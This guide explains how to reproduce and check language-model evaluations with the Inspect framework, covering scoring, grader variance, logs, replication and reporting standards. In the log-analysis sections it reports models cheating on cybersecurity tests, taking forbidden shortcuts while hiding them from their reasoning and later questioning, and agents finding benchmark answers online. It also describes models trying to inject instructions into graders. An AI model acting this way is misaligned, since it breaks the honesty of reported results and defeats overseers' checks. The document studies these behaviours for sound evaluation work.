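These errors don't affect all models equally. If one model tends to answer in a single word and another in full sentences, `exact()` will favour the first even if their answers are equally correct. Comparing a chat product with an API has the same problem, since their answers often differ in length and formatting.

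`match()` ignores currency symbols and the commas in large numbers when its numeric option is on. But the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* notes that `match()` keeps percent signs, because a figure such as "60%" is ambiguous. A tester whose answer key contains percentages should try a few replies with and without the sign before running the test.

For some failures, Inspect records a reason along with the grade. If a model scores 80% and another 10% of its answers are labeled "invalid_response_format", the tester should read some of those answers. They may be factually correct but worded in a way the scorer doesn't recognize.

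### A grader that varies

If the tester doesn't name a grader, the built-in model-graded scorers use the model under test. In a comparison of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, each would then grade its own answers, and the more lenient grader might appear to be the better model. The task file above prevents this with `required=True`.

Even a separate grader may pass a borderline answer in one run and fail it in the next, because by default it runs with the provider's own settings, which often means a temperature of about 1. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

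A security measure also adds variation. A model could try to cheat by writing text that looks like an instruction to the grader. To make this harder, Inspect puts a new random code in the markers around the answer each time it requests a grade, so the model can't fake a matching marker. The grader's input therefore differs slightly every time, even for the same answer. A tester can make the input identical by writing a grading prompt without the code, but this removes some of the protection.

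Regrading saved answers shows how much of the variation comes from the grader. The command `inspect score` regrades the answers in a log without running the tested model again. If two runs of the nutrition test disagree on 8% of items, and two gradings of the same answers disagree on 3%, the grader accounts for more than a third of the apparent inconsistency. This is because within-item variance is half the disagreement rate, which gives a total of 0.04, with 0.015 from the grader.

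A tester can also use several graders and have them vote. The documentation is inconsistent about ties. According to *Using Models*, the grade from the first model on the list wins. According to *Model Grading*, a grade needs more than half the votes, and the answer is otherwise left unscored. *Model Grading* is probably more up to date, because it mentions the other rule as earlier behaviour. Three graders avoid most ties but triple the number of grading requests.

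Voting reduces random errors but not shared ones. If all three graders accept vague answers, the score will be too high and very stable, so the tester still needs to check a random sample by hand.

### When the software changes

A new version of Inspect can change a score without any change to the model or the task file. Several recent entries in Inspect's changelog describe changes of this kind:

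| Version | Date in 2026 | Change | Tests it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3.277 | October 6 | `exact()` and `f1()` no longer give full marks when the right answer becomes empty after text clean-up | Short-answer tests with unusual answer keys |
| 0.3.278 | October 9 | Prompts that put text before an image now keep that order | Tests with images |
| 0.3.287 | October 31 | Inspect rejects blank answer options, which could shift the letters of the others | Multiple-choice tests with gaps in the data |

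The developers warn that "baselines may shift on rerun" after the image change. The other two changes fix errors, so the newer score is more trustworthy than the older one. A second tester who gets a different result should therefore check the version before concluding that the first result was wrong or that the model has changed.

Two people who run the same command to install Inspect on the same day could get different versions if their computers have different versions of Python. Inspect has required Python 3.11 or later since version 0.3.281. On a computer with Python 3.10, the usual installation command normally picks the newest compatible release, which would be 0.3.280.

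Other packages can matter just as much. Anthropic's API now rejects a temperature setting, and Inspect no longer sends one to any Claude model. Someone who uses the current version of Inspect to rerun an older Claude test that set the temperature to zero will see only a warning and get answers generated at Anthropic's default temperature.

Using a fixed version of Inspect solves most of these problems as long as that version still works. When Perplexity moved its Sonar models to a different API, requests from Inspect versions before 0.3.283 failed, so a tester who needed an earlier version for an exact rerun could no longer reach the models.

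Some tests use a version of Inspect that nobody else can install. A log on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, records a development build from December 2025. It also shows that the tester's copy of the code contained changes not yet saved to its public history. A second tester could find a similar build but could not be sure it was the same.

### Connecting a chatbot that has no standard API

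Inspect works with the APIs of the main AI companies, companies that host open models, and models on the tester's own computer. It also works with the many services that use the same API format as OpenAI.

For anything else, a tester can write a connector. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* explains that this is a piece of Python code with a `generate()` method, which receives the conversation and returns a reply. Suppose a clinic has a chatbot on its website and gives researchers a way to send it messages. The core of a connector might look like this, where `ask_clinic` is a function that the tester writes to send one message:

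```python
class ClinicChatbot(ModelAPI):
    async def generate(self, input, tools, tool_choice, config):
        request = {"message": input[-1].text}
        reply = await ask_clinic(request)
        output = ModelOutput.from_content(self.model_name, reply["text"])
        return output, ModelCall.create(request=request, response=reply)

@modelapi(name="clinic")
def clinic():
    return ClinicChatbot
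```

After registering the connector, the tester can run the same 200 questions with `--model clinic/website`. The last line of the method saves the raw request and reply, which helps the tester check whether the connector altered either one.

This connector ignores `config`, the object that holds the temperature and other generation settings, because the clinic's chatbot has no such options. If the tester typed `--temperature 0` anyway, the configuration would list a temperature that the chatbot never received.

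In principle, `ask_clinic` could control a web browser and type into ChatGPT, much as Wang and colleagues' software did. Inspect would then handle the repeats and scoring, but the tester would have to build and maintain the browser software and would face the same limits in the provider's terms of service.

A simpler option is to collect chat answers by hand and use Inspect only to score them. The tester writes a solver that loads each saved answer from a file instead of calling a model. The same grader and criteria then apply to answers from both ChatGPT and the API, so a difference between them is less likely to come from the grading.

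None of these methods reveals what happens inside the provider's systems, because Inspect records only what it sends and what comes back. It can't show ChatGPT's hidden system prompt, detect every switch to another model, or hold the provider's servers and filters constant. For example, DeepSeek retired the model name "deepseek-v4-flash" on September 10, 2026, and has since answered requests for it with a newer model, V4.1 Flash. An unchanged task file that requests the old name now tests a different model.

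## What to log and what a log lets others check

How much others can check depends on what the tester records. For example, DeepSeek switched to a newer model under the old name. A second tester could work this out only if the first had recorded the model name and date for each answer, not just a table of scores.

### Four records of one answer

The table compares four ways to record the same question and answer.

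| What a second tester may ask | Screenshot | Shared chat link or account export | Spreadsheet of pasted text | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the exact question? | Shown if it fits in the picture | Yes | If the tester pasted it | Yes |
| How did the answer look on the page? | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Did other messages come before it? | Only if they are in view | Yes, within that conversation | Only if the tester noted it | Yes |
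| Which model answered? | The menu name, if in view | Depends on the provider | Whatever the tester typed | The name in the request, and often the name in the response |
| What were the settings? | Rarely shown | Rarely shown | Whatever the tester typed | The settings the tester chose |
| Why did the answer get its mark? | No | No | If there is a column for it | Yes, if the scorer gives a reason |
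| Would another marking rule change the score? | After retyping the answer | After copying out the text | Yes | Yes |
| Did the tester leave out any answers? | No | An export may show this | Only if the numbering has gaps | Yes for that run, but not for other runs |

Unlike the other records, a shared link opens a page that the provider hosts, so the tester can't easily alter the text. The link may later stop working, though. An account export may show that the tester asked a question ten times and reported one answer, but it can also expose every other conversation in the account.

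A spreadsheet is the easiest chat record to rescore, but copying mistakes don't show in it, so a second tester also needs the saved pages to find them. If the first tester later loads the answers into Inspect for scoring, Inspect's log will record the scoring but not the original conversation.

### Inside an Inspect log

Inspect writes a log for every test it runs. The table applies the log fields in *Log Files*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), to the nutrition test, in which each model answers 200 questions five times.

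| Field | What it holds | What a second tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Whether the run succeeded, failed or never finished | Whether the score covers the whole test |
| `eval` | The task, model and start time, with details of the software and code version | Whether both testers used the same test |
| `plan` | The solver and generation settings | The output limit and reasoning level |
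| `samples` | The question, marking rule, messages, tool calls, reply and score for each of the 1,000 answers | Whether each mark is right |
| `reductions` and `results` | The combined score for each question, and the overall score | Whether the totals follow from the marks |
| `stats` | The number of tokens the model read and wrote | Whether one model wrote far more than another |
| `error` | The error message, if the run failed | Why it stopped |
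| `log_updates` | Later changes to the log's labels and notes, with an author and reason | What the tester changed afterwards |

Inspect logs the complete messages, but by default it keeps the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Those raw records are enough to check, for example, that Inspect did not send a temperature. The `--log-model-api` option keeps every raw call, which makes the log file larger.

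The command `inspect view` opens the logs in a browser, where a reader can look through the messages and scoring decisions, according to AISI's *Log Viewer*. Someone without programming experience can therefore read a failed answer next to the grader's explanation. A second tester who wants to rerun the test can use `inspect log export-config` to turn the log into a settings file that Inspect can use directly, but they still need the task file and the questions.

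If a run stops because of a network fault, `inspect eval-retry` resumes it and reuses the finished answers. It writes a new log and keeps the old one. Inspect needs a fixed ID for each question to match the answers correctly. The `id` column in `nutrition.csv` provides these IDs.

If a run fails on Monday and the tester resumes it on Friday, the final score may combine answers from two versions of the model. A second tester should check the time of each answer as well as the start time of the run.

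### Correcting a grading error

Suppose six of the nutrition questions ask for recommended daily amounts without naming a country, and the marking rules accept only the UK figures. After reading the failed answers, the tester decides to accept the US figures too.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the correction | 830 of 1,000 | 840 of 1,000 |
| Score before | 83.0% | 84.0% |
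| Failed answers to the six questions | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Failed answers that the new rules accept | 22 | 5 |
| Right answers after the correction | 852 of 1,000 | 845 of 1,000 |
| Score after | 85.2% | 84.5% |

The correction changes which model is ahead, though both leads are small enough to be due to chance. The tester needs no new answers from the models, so only the marking changes the scores.

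The tester could make the correction by changing the six rules in a copy of the log and regrading all the answers with `inspect score`. But the grader may mark the same answer differently each time. At the 3% disagreement rate used earlier, about 30 of Model A's 1,000 grades would change by chance, more than the 22 the tester wants to correct.

Regrading only the 60 answers to the six questions is better than regrading the whole log. Inspect's `edit_score()` function changes a single grade, keeps the old one, records who changed it and why, and recalculates the total. The tester can save the result as a new file so others can compare the two versions. Regrading the whole log makes more sense when the fault affects every answer, as when a text-matching scorer searches the wrong part of the reply.

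Grading errors have also affected well-known tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give two examples. A scoring bug led METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, overly strict marking led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. (This paper is separate from Kirgis and colleagues' study of delusional conversations.)

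### What researchers have found in logs

Most of the evidence that reading logs changes conclusions comes from tests of AI agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it finishes, and readers can learn little about those steps from a score of right or wrong.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They then used language models to search the logs for errors and shortcuts. One of their analyses covered 1,634 logs from three benchmarks.

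The most serious problem was in an agent supplied with τ-bench, the customer service test. The agent's instructions contained worked examples from the test, so its scores were unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the agent from their results. They could not have found the leak from the scores alone, because an agent that has seen the answers can score as well as a capable one.

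They also found eight cases in which an agent obtained the answer to a task by finding the benchmark's data on Hugging Face or in a paper online. So few cases probably made little difference to the overall rankings. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Some of these tasks would have failed anyway, so the obstacles probably caused fewer than 40% of the failures.

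Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, using the logs of 13 models. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy that the agent had to follow.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions.
- Eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The researchers measured how often an agent completed a task in all five of its runs. The average was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% after they removed 25 tasks they considered faulty. These figures imply an average of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that almost every agent fails always raises the score, so the increase doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. The stronger evidence is that the researchers checked the tasks by hand, and that another team had already found many of the same errors.

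The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on this measure, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy as they were to persuade Gemini. A company choosing between the two would want to know this, although the ratio is uncertain because the comparison used only 13 tasks.

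### Refusals and forbidden shortcuts

Some failures are poor evidence of what a model can do. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) describes a study of 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's misuse filter in 30%. An ordinary success rate counts all of these attempts as failures.

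Suppose a model succeeds in 35% of all attempts and a filter blocks 30%. Its success rate in the unblocked attempts is 35/70, or 50%. This second rate is more useful for a claim about the model's ability, while the overall 35% is more useful for a claim about what users get, if they face the same filter.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to count refusals. Researchers from AISI and several other organisations ran 40 cybersecurity tasks ten times each and found unexpectedly low scores. In some of the logs, they saw models calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they used a language model to sort the attempts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

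The automated labels matched human labels 99.0% of the time in a check of 400 logs, but a single researcher supplied the human labels. The paper also names GPT-5 as the labelling model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced the automated labels.

Dubois and colleagues also mention a problem with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages included a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested. A reader who looked only at the scores would not have seen this problem.

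In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis had sometimes tried to complete cybersecurity tasks with methods that broke the rules, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not part of the task. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, there were five models, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

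AISI used a language model to find these attempts and warns that it may have missed some. AISI reviews the logs by hand before publishing a capability result and says that, as far as it knows, none of its reported successes came from cheating.

A model that answers single questions without tools has fewer chances to behave unexpectedly, so the nutrition logs would probably contain fewer surprises. They could still show a wrong answer key, a refusal or a reply cut short by the output limit. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that a tester with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on more runs. That can be true when random error is the main problem, but more runs would repeat any fault in the answer key. Reading 50 random answers from each model takes little effort and could reveal such a fault.

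### What a log leaves out

An API log can't show what the provider did between the request and the reply. Kapoor and colleagues found, for example, that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other companies, could by default serve versions of a model with different number formats under the same name. Two runs could therefore use different versions even though their logs list identical settings.

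A log may also lack the model's full reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it or none at all. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of part of its cheating analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

A log is better evidence of a model's actions than of the reasons for them, because even a complete record of the model's reasoning may not explain what it did. In AISI's tests, models often took a forbidden shortcut without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they did not consistently acknowledge it when asked afterwards.

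Readers also need to know the rules of the test. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses to find cheating. CAISI gives the reviewing models the log, a list of known forms of cheating, the original score and information about the intended solution. Without that information about the solution, a reviewer might mistake an unusual but legitimate approach for a shortcut.

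A log doesn't prove that the tester was honest. Someone could run a test five times and publish only the log with the best score. Inspect's edit history records changes made with its editing functions, but a person can also alter the file in other ways. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists as unsolved problems whether logs contain enough evidence and whether the conclusions people draw from them are valid.

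### Publishing logs

Kapoor and colleagues released all their agent logs, about 2.5 billion tokens, so other researchers can look for problems the team missed. For many tests, though, publishing full logs could expose private information or spoil the questions for later use.

Privacy matters most when the questions come from real people. Even without a name, a health question may identify the person who wrote it through an unusual combination of age, illness and location. Removing those details protects the person but changes the question, so a second tester cannot repeat the original request exactly. Screenshots can also reveal private information if they show the tester's name or the titles of other chats.

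An Inspect log also shows each question next to its marking rule. If a company later collects a published log as training data, its next model may do well because it has seen the answers. A model with web search could find them online without having trained on them, as agents did in the eight cases on the leaderboard.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details from the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. This is a reasonable compromise, but everyone else must trust those evaluators and whoever chooses them. How much of the logs to publish depends on the questions.

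| Questions in the test | Main risk | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| An existing public benchmark | Small, because the questions are already public | Publish the full log |
| New questions for a single study | Later tests can't safely reuse them | Publish the full log and write new questions next time |
| New questions for repeated use | Future models may learn the answers | Publish the settings, the score for each item and a few examples, and show reviewers the rest |
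| Real users' messages | Readers may identify someone | Publish only what the users agreed to, and give reviewers controlled access where consent allows |

A tester who withholds a log can still publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if the file changes. A reviewer who receives the log later can recalculate the hash to check that the file is still the same.

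## Repeating a published evaluation and judging whether it holds

Someone checking a published result should start with whatever the first tester saved, and collect new answers only afterwards. Rescoring saved answers costs little, and it can reveal a marking error that would otherwise look like a change in the chatbot. The work has four stages:

1. Establish what the first tester tested.
2. Rescore the saved answers.
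3. Rerun the original configuration, if it still exists.
4. Replicate the claim with new data.

| Stage | What a mismatch shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Establish | The write-up describes a different test from the code or logs | That the score is wrong |
| Rescore | The score contains a mistake or depends on a debatable marking rule | That the chatbot has changed |
| Rerun | If the gap exceeds ordinary variation, the software, the settings or the provider's systems differ | That the first tester made a mistake |
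| Replicate | The claim doesn't extend to the new questions, product or date | That the original numbers are wrong |

A rerun that matches the published result can also be misleading, because it uses the same questions and answer key as the original and so will reproduce any fault in them.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) offer a useful method for the first stage. They checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks by reconstructing each one twice, once from its documentation and once from its released code, and noting where the two versions disagreed. They also listed the settings they had to choose themselves because neither source specified them. Each of those choices could cause a later mismatch.

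This stage can also show that a full rerun is impossible. One of the eight benchmarks, SecBench, has a reported 47,910 questions, but its developers released only 3,000. Berriche and colleagues scored the 661 of those that were multiple-choice questions in English.

### A result that reports only "we asked ChatGPT in March"

Suppose an article from April 2026 reports: "We asked ChatGPT in March for the maximum daily dose of 50 common medicines, and it got 15 wrong." The article doesn't include the questions or the answers.

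The date doesn't identify a version. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16, 2026, so answers from March 10 and March 20 could have come from different versions even if the menu showed the same name. The article also leaves out the plan, the model, the search setting, the number of repeats and the source of the correct doses.

The second tester should first write to the authors, who may still have the conversations in their account. Those would supply the questions, dates and answers, so the tester could rescore the answers. If the authors don't reply, the tester can only attempt a replication.

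The second tester writes 200 questions about doses and asks each one three times in new chats. ChatGPT gives a wrong dose in 8% of its answers. The original rate was 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 43%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. It could instead come from a newer model, more familiar medicines or more lenient marking.

The tester can therefore report that the 30% figure doesn't describe the current product under the recorded conditions, but not that the article was wrong about March. A result of 27% would have supported the broad claim that ChatGPT often gets doses wrong, but the article's number would still be unchecked.

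### A result with code, a snapshot and logs

Suppose a paper reports that a dated model snapshot answered 88.0% of 200 first-aid questions correctly, averaged over five runs. The paper includes the Inspect task file, the snapshot's name and the full logs.

| Stage | What the second tester finds | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Establish | The settings in the paper, the task file and the logs agree | The write-up describes the test accurately |
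| Rescore | 30 of the 120 failed answers are correct, which raises the score to 91.0% | The scorer was too strict |
| Rerun | Five new runs score 90.4% with the corrected marking | The result holds for these questions |
| Replicate | 200 new questions score 83.0% | The paper's score is too high for first-aid questions in general |

When rescoring, the tester should also read some of the answers that the scorer accepted. Otherwise, the corrections can only raise the score.

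The rerun differs from the rescored result by 0.6 points. If test–retest agreement is 95%, the standard error of the difference between two sets of five runs is about 0.7 points, so the gap is well within ordinary variation. A rerun score of 86% would have differed by about seven standard errors, which is too much for ordinary variation to explain. Even then, the tester would need to compare the returned model names, the Inspect versions and the number of empty or shortened answers before concluding that the provider had changed something.

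The exact version of the evaluation code matters even when anyone can download the model. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user tested a small open model with the latest version of the leaderboard's evaluation software and could not reproduce the published score. The user asked which version and options the leaderboard had used.

The model scores 7.4 points lower on the new first-aid questions than in the rerun of the original ones, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the originals during training. To find out which, the tester could run both sets through an open model released before the original questions came out. If that model's score also drops by about seven points, the new questions are probably harder. If it scores about the same on both sets, the tested model may have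 seen the originals.

This paper is far easier to check than the article about medicines, but its result applies to the API, not to ChatGPT.

### When two implementations give different scores

Two testers can get very different scores from the same model on the same questions because they wrote different code to ask the questions and read the answers.

Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark whose released code stopped each answer at the first line break. That can work for a model that answers on the first line. But Qwen3.6, an open model, writes out its reasoning first, so the code cut it off before it answered, and the scorer received an empty reply.

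Berriche and colleagues gave the model enough tokens to finish and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer. The score rose by 85.9 percentage points, so the original score can't have been above 14.1%. The fault affected only one of the ten models, so a tester who tried the code on any of the others could have concluded that it worked.

Rescoring could not have corrected this result, because the saved answers were blank. It would still have been the right place to start, since anyone who opened the file would have noticed the problem. In their own analysis, Berriche and colleagues likewise rescored saved answers to test a change in marking, but generated new answers to test a change in the prompt or settings.

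Letting a model write freely can cause the opposite problem. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, ran the same model on the same civics questions in two ways. The model scored 20.8% when it was sent only the question and its reply was searched for an option letter, and 93.9% when it was told to put its answer in a marked box. Without a rule for when to stop, the model had kept writing past its answer, and the search once picked out the letter "W", which was not an option.

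The 73-point gap reflects two changes, because the box method altered both the prompt and the way the code extracted the answer. Rescoring the old replies with a better search would show how much of the gap came from extraction alone.

Strict format rules also affected Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models. In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user called ChuckMcSneed asked why that model's mathematics score was so low. The leaderboard's staff replied that the scorer rejected even correct answers unless they followed a set phrase.

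Hugging Face later replaced the scorer. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), it announced that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. The documentation for the new scorer, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, compares three scorers on a mathematics benchmark:

| Scorer | Score |
|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | 8.0% |
| Qwen's scorer | 12.9% |
| Math-Verify | 13.3% |

A scorer that accepts wrong answers would also produce a high score, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. Choosing between scorers requires checking by hand a sample of the answers they disagree on.

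Two testers can get different scores that are both right because they define success differently. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) regraded saved outputs from several tests of AI agents. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition and 13.3% under another. That 20.9-point gap is the largest in their regrading experiments. A second tester who found this gap would need to know which definition the first had used, and would have no reason to suspect a bug.

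### How large an ordinary mismatch is

Gaps of 70 or 80 points are rare. Berriche and colleagues found that using a different program to read the answers changed the scores of eight of the ten models, by up to 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) compares published results for other teams' models with results from its own rewritten versions of several benchmarks. Across 18 comparisons, the median gap was about two points, but results on two of the programming tests differed by about 13. On one of them, HumanEval, the model Dream-7B scored 44.5%, compared with a published 57.9%. The paper attributes the two large gaps to differences in how the original scripts generated or cleaned up the code.

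For multiple-choice questions, even visibly different implementations may produce similar scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared how four software libraries present the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Each library used different prompt wording, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores closely matched its independent results.

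The company that serves an open model can affect an evaluation's results more than the prompt does. Epoch AI found that some companies returned empty or shortened replies. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning level that the tester had set through OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels, even though the tester's settings would have looked correct.

Chance and small differences in code can therefore explain a gap of two points on a few hundred questions. If the gap is 20 points, the tester should look for unreadable answers before concluding anything about the model. Published scores rarely come with the counts needed for this check. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped attempts beside the main score.

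### Shared tests in Inspect Evals

A second tester who can run the first tester's code doesn't have to guess at its details. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, explained that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. With the shared version, a tester can run a whole benchmark with one command:

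```
inspect eval inspect_evals/arc_challenge --model openai/gpt-5-nano
```

The Inspect Evals collection has grown quickly. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) counted more than 70 evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* now reports more than 120 implementations, some with several tasks, and more than 200 tasks in total.

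That growth made thorough checking hard to sustain. Until May 2026, contributors submitted their code to the main collection, where it went through a long quality review. Since May 8, they have kept new tests in their own repositories and submitted a short file that points to them. A new test has to meet four requirements:

- It depends on Inspect.
- It marks its tasks in the way Inspect expects.
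- It includes a standard Python project file.
- It fixes the versions of any outside data or other assets.

These requirements help other people run the test, but they don't establish that the questions are sound or that the scores match those in the original paper. Inspect Evals describes its current checks on outside tests as "fairly minimal", and most of its quality results inform users without blocking a submission. Anyone repeating a test should therefore check whether it is in the main collection or only in the register.

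The new system does make versions easier to manage, because each registered test installs separately and an update to one can't break another. The main collection is less flexible, since its November release, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) from Generality Labs, the non-profit that maintains it, requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later. Someone rerunning a test with an older version of Inspect would also need an older version of the collection.

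Anyone who finds a fault can report it and upload the Inspect logs that demonstrate it. Generality Labs then reviews the logs to judge how serious the problem is. It accepts code changes only from contributors it has already approved.

Inspect Evals is one of several shared collections. The research group EleutherAI maintains the evaluation harness that the Open LLM Leaderboard used, and many researchers use it to test open models. Stanford University's HELM puts more emphasis on breadth. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes HELM as covering many scenarios, reporting several measures and comparing models under standard conditions.

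The same benchmark can produce different scores in different frameworks. Masters and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2023 in which LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with code from the University of California, Berkeley and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness. The two used different prompts and different methods of reading answers. A tester repeating an evaluation should use the original framework and version, even if another framework is better. Switching frameworks tests whether the result holds in different software.

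Comparing saved results across frameworks also takes extra work. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) notes that EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect save results in incompatible formats. It proposes a common format and a shared database, with fields for the settings that determine whether two scores are comparable.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

Two official documents set out what a tester should record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. No final version appears to have come out.

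The other document, *Best Practice* (July 2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of government bodies in ten countries or regions, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators in particular. The table combines its recommendations with the parts of the NIST draft that Princeton University researchers describe in their comment on that draft.

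| What to record or report | Source | Is it possible in a chat test? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, provider and exact code version | Network | Only partly, because the provider hides the exact model version |
| Prompts and settings | Both | Only the visible ones |
| Uncertainty in the score | Both | Yes, if the tester repeats the questions |
| Results for each item | NIST draft | Yes |
| Full inputs and outputs | Network, for the tester to keep; NIST draft, as an emerging practice to release | The visible conversation, without the hidden instructions |
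| Claims with suitable qualifications | NIST draft | Yes |

The network also asks testers to keep the grader's log, label practice runs separately from final ones, and document each change to a prompt while developing a test. These records would help a second tester discover, for example, that the first had tried 20 prompts and reported only the best.

But a tester could follow the network's advice on keeping logs and still not publish enough for anyone else to rescore the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), makes a broader case for disclosure that extends beyond automated tests.

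Neither document provides a method for testing consumer chat interfaces. NIST says its draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agent systems. The network's document covers only automated evaluations of models and leaves out the interpretation of results. It recommends that a test reflect the conditions in which people will use the model, which is a good reason to test the chat product, but it doesn't explain how to handle accounts, memory or hidden instructions.

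The network recommends checking early results against published scores and investigating large discrepancies to detect faults in how a provider serves a model. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but a tester who looks for them only when the scores disagree will tend to confirm published results, including wrong ones. Applying the same checks whether or not the scores match would avoid this.

Princeton's researchers also want the final NIST document to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The change would help people who repeat a published evaluation, because they need repeated runs to judge a mismatch between their results and the original ones.

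### How far open frameworks lower the barrier

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* argues that sharing its tools and methods makes evaluation easier for others. It reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and that METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to the code.

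This is good evidence that Inspect saves work for specialists. Both organisations already employed people who could build such tools, so their experience is weaker evidence that it would help a doctor or journalist who wants to check a claim about ChatGPT. Inspect would spare that person from writing code to send requests and save answers, but they would still need to install Python packages, manage API keys and understand what the scorer does.

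Fees are low for short answers. At $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 answers of 400 tokens each would cost about $4. Tests of agents can cost much more. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per attempt, running 500 tasks five times would cost about $4,600. Some tests also need more than an ordinary laptop. Generality Labs suggests 100 GB of free disk space for the full collection, and a few of its tests need up to 32 GB of memory.

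Published logs can remove the fees and much of the programming involved in repeating an evaluation. Epoch AI stores the prompt, answer and score for each question in its benchmark tests and displays them in Inspect's log viewer.

No framework can bring back a model that the provider has retired, so the saved answers may be all that remains of the original test. Masters and colleagues make this argument for agents, where repeating the work is especially expensive. Inspect has made claims about models much easier to replicate, but it has helped far less with claims about ChatGPT, because a framework doesn't give testers the hidden configuration of a consumer product.

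### Access to the consumer configuration

Pu and colleagues argue that researchers can't solve this problem by themselves, so they call for a mandatory research API that reproduces consumer health chatbots. Without one, they write, society would leave the assessment of these products to the companies that sell them.

To illustrate the stakes, they cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. A court would have to establish whether this happened. To test for such behaviour across hundreds of simulated patients, an outside researcher would need control over the memories and instructions that reach the model, and the ordinary API does not provide that control.

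Companies could object that people could use large-scale access to learn how to evade safety filters, and that competitors could train their own models on the answers. They could also point out that memory and connected medical records contain private information, and that another service would cost money to maintain, which would burden a small company more than OpenAI.

Most of these objections concern the terms of access. A company could approve researchers, limit their requests and return answers without revealing the system prompt. Researchers could use invented patients instead of real records. The cost is harder to avoid, though regulators could start with the products that have the most users.

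Changes to the product are a harder problem. Pu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, but the model was no longer available there by early August. An API that always matched the current product would have helped with their April test, but it would not have let anyone rerun that test in August. To allow that, the company would also have to keep old configurations running for a fixed period, which would raise the cost further.

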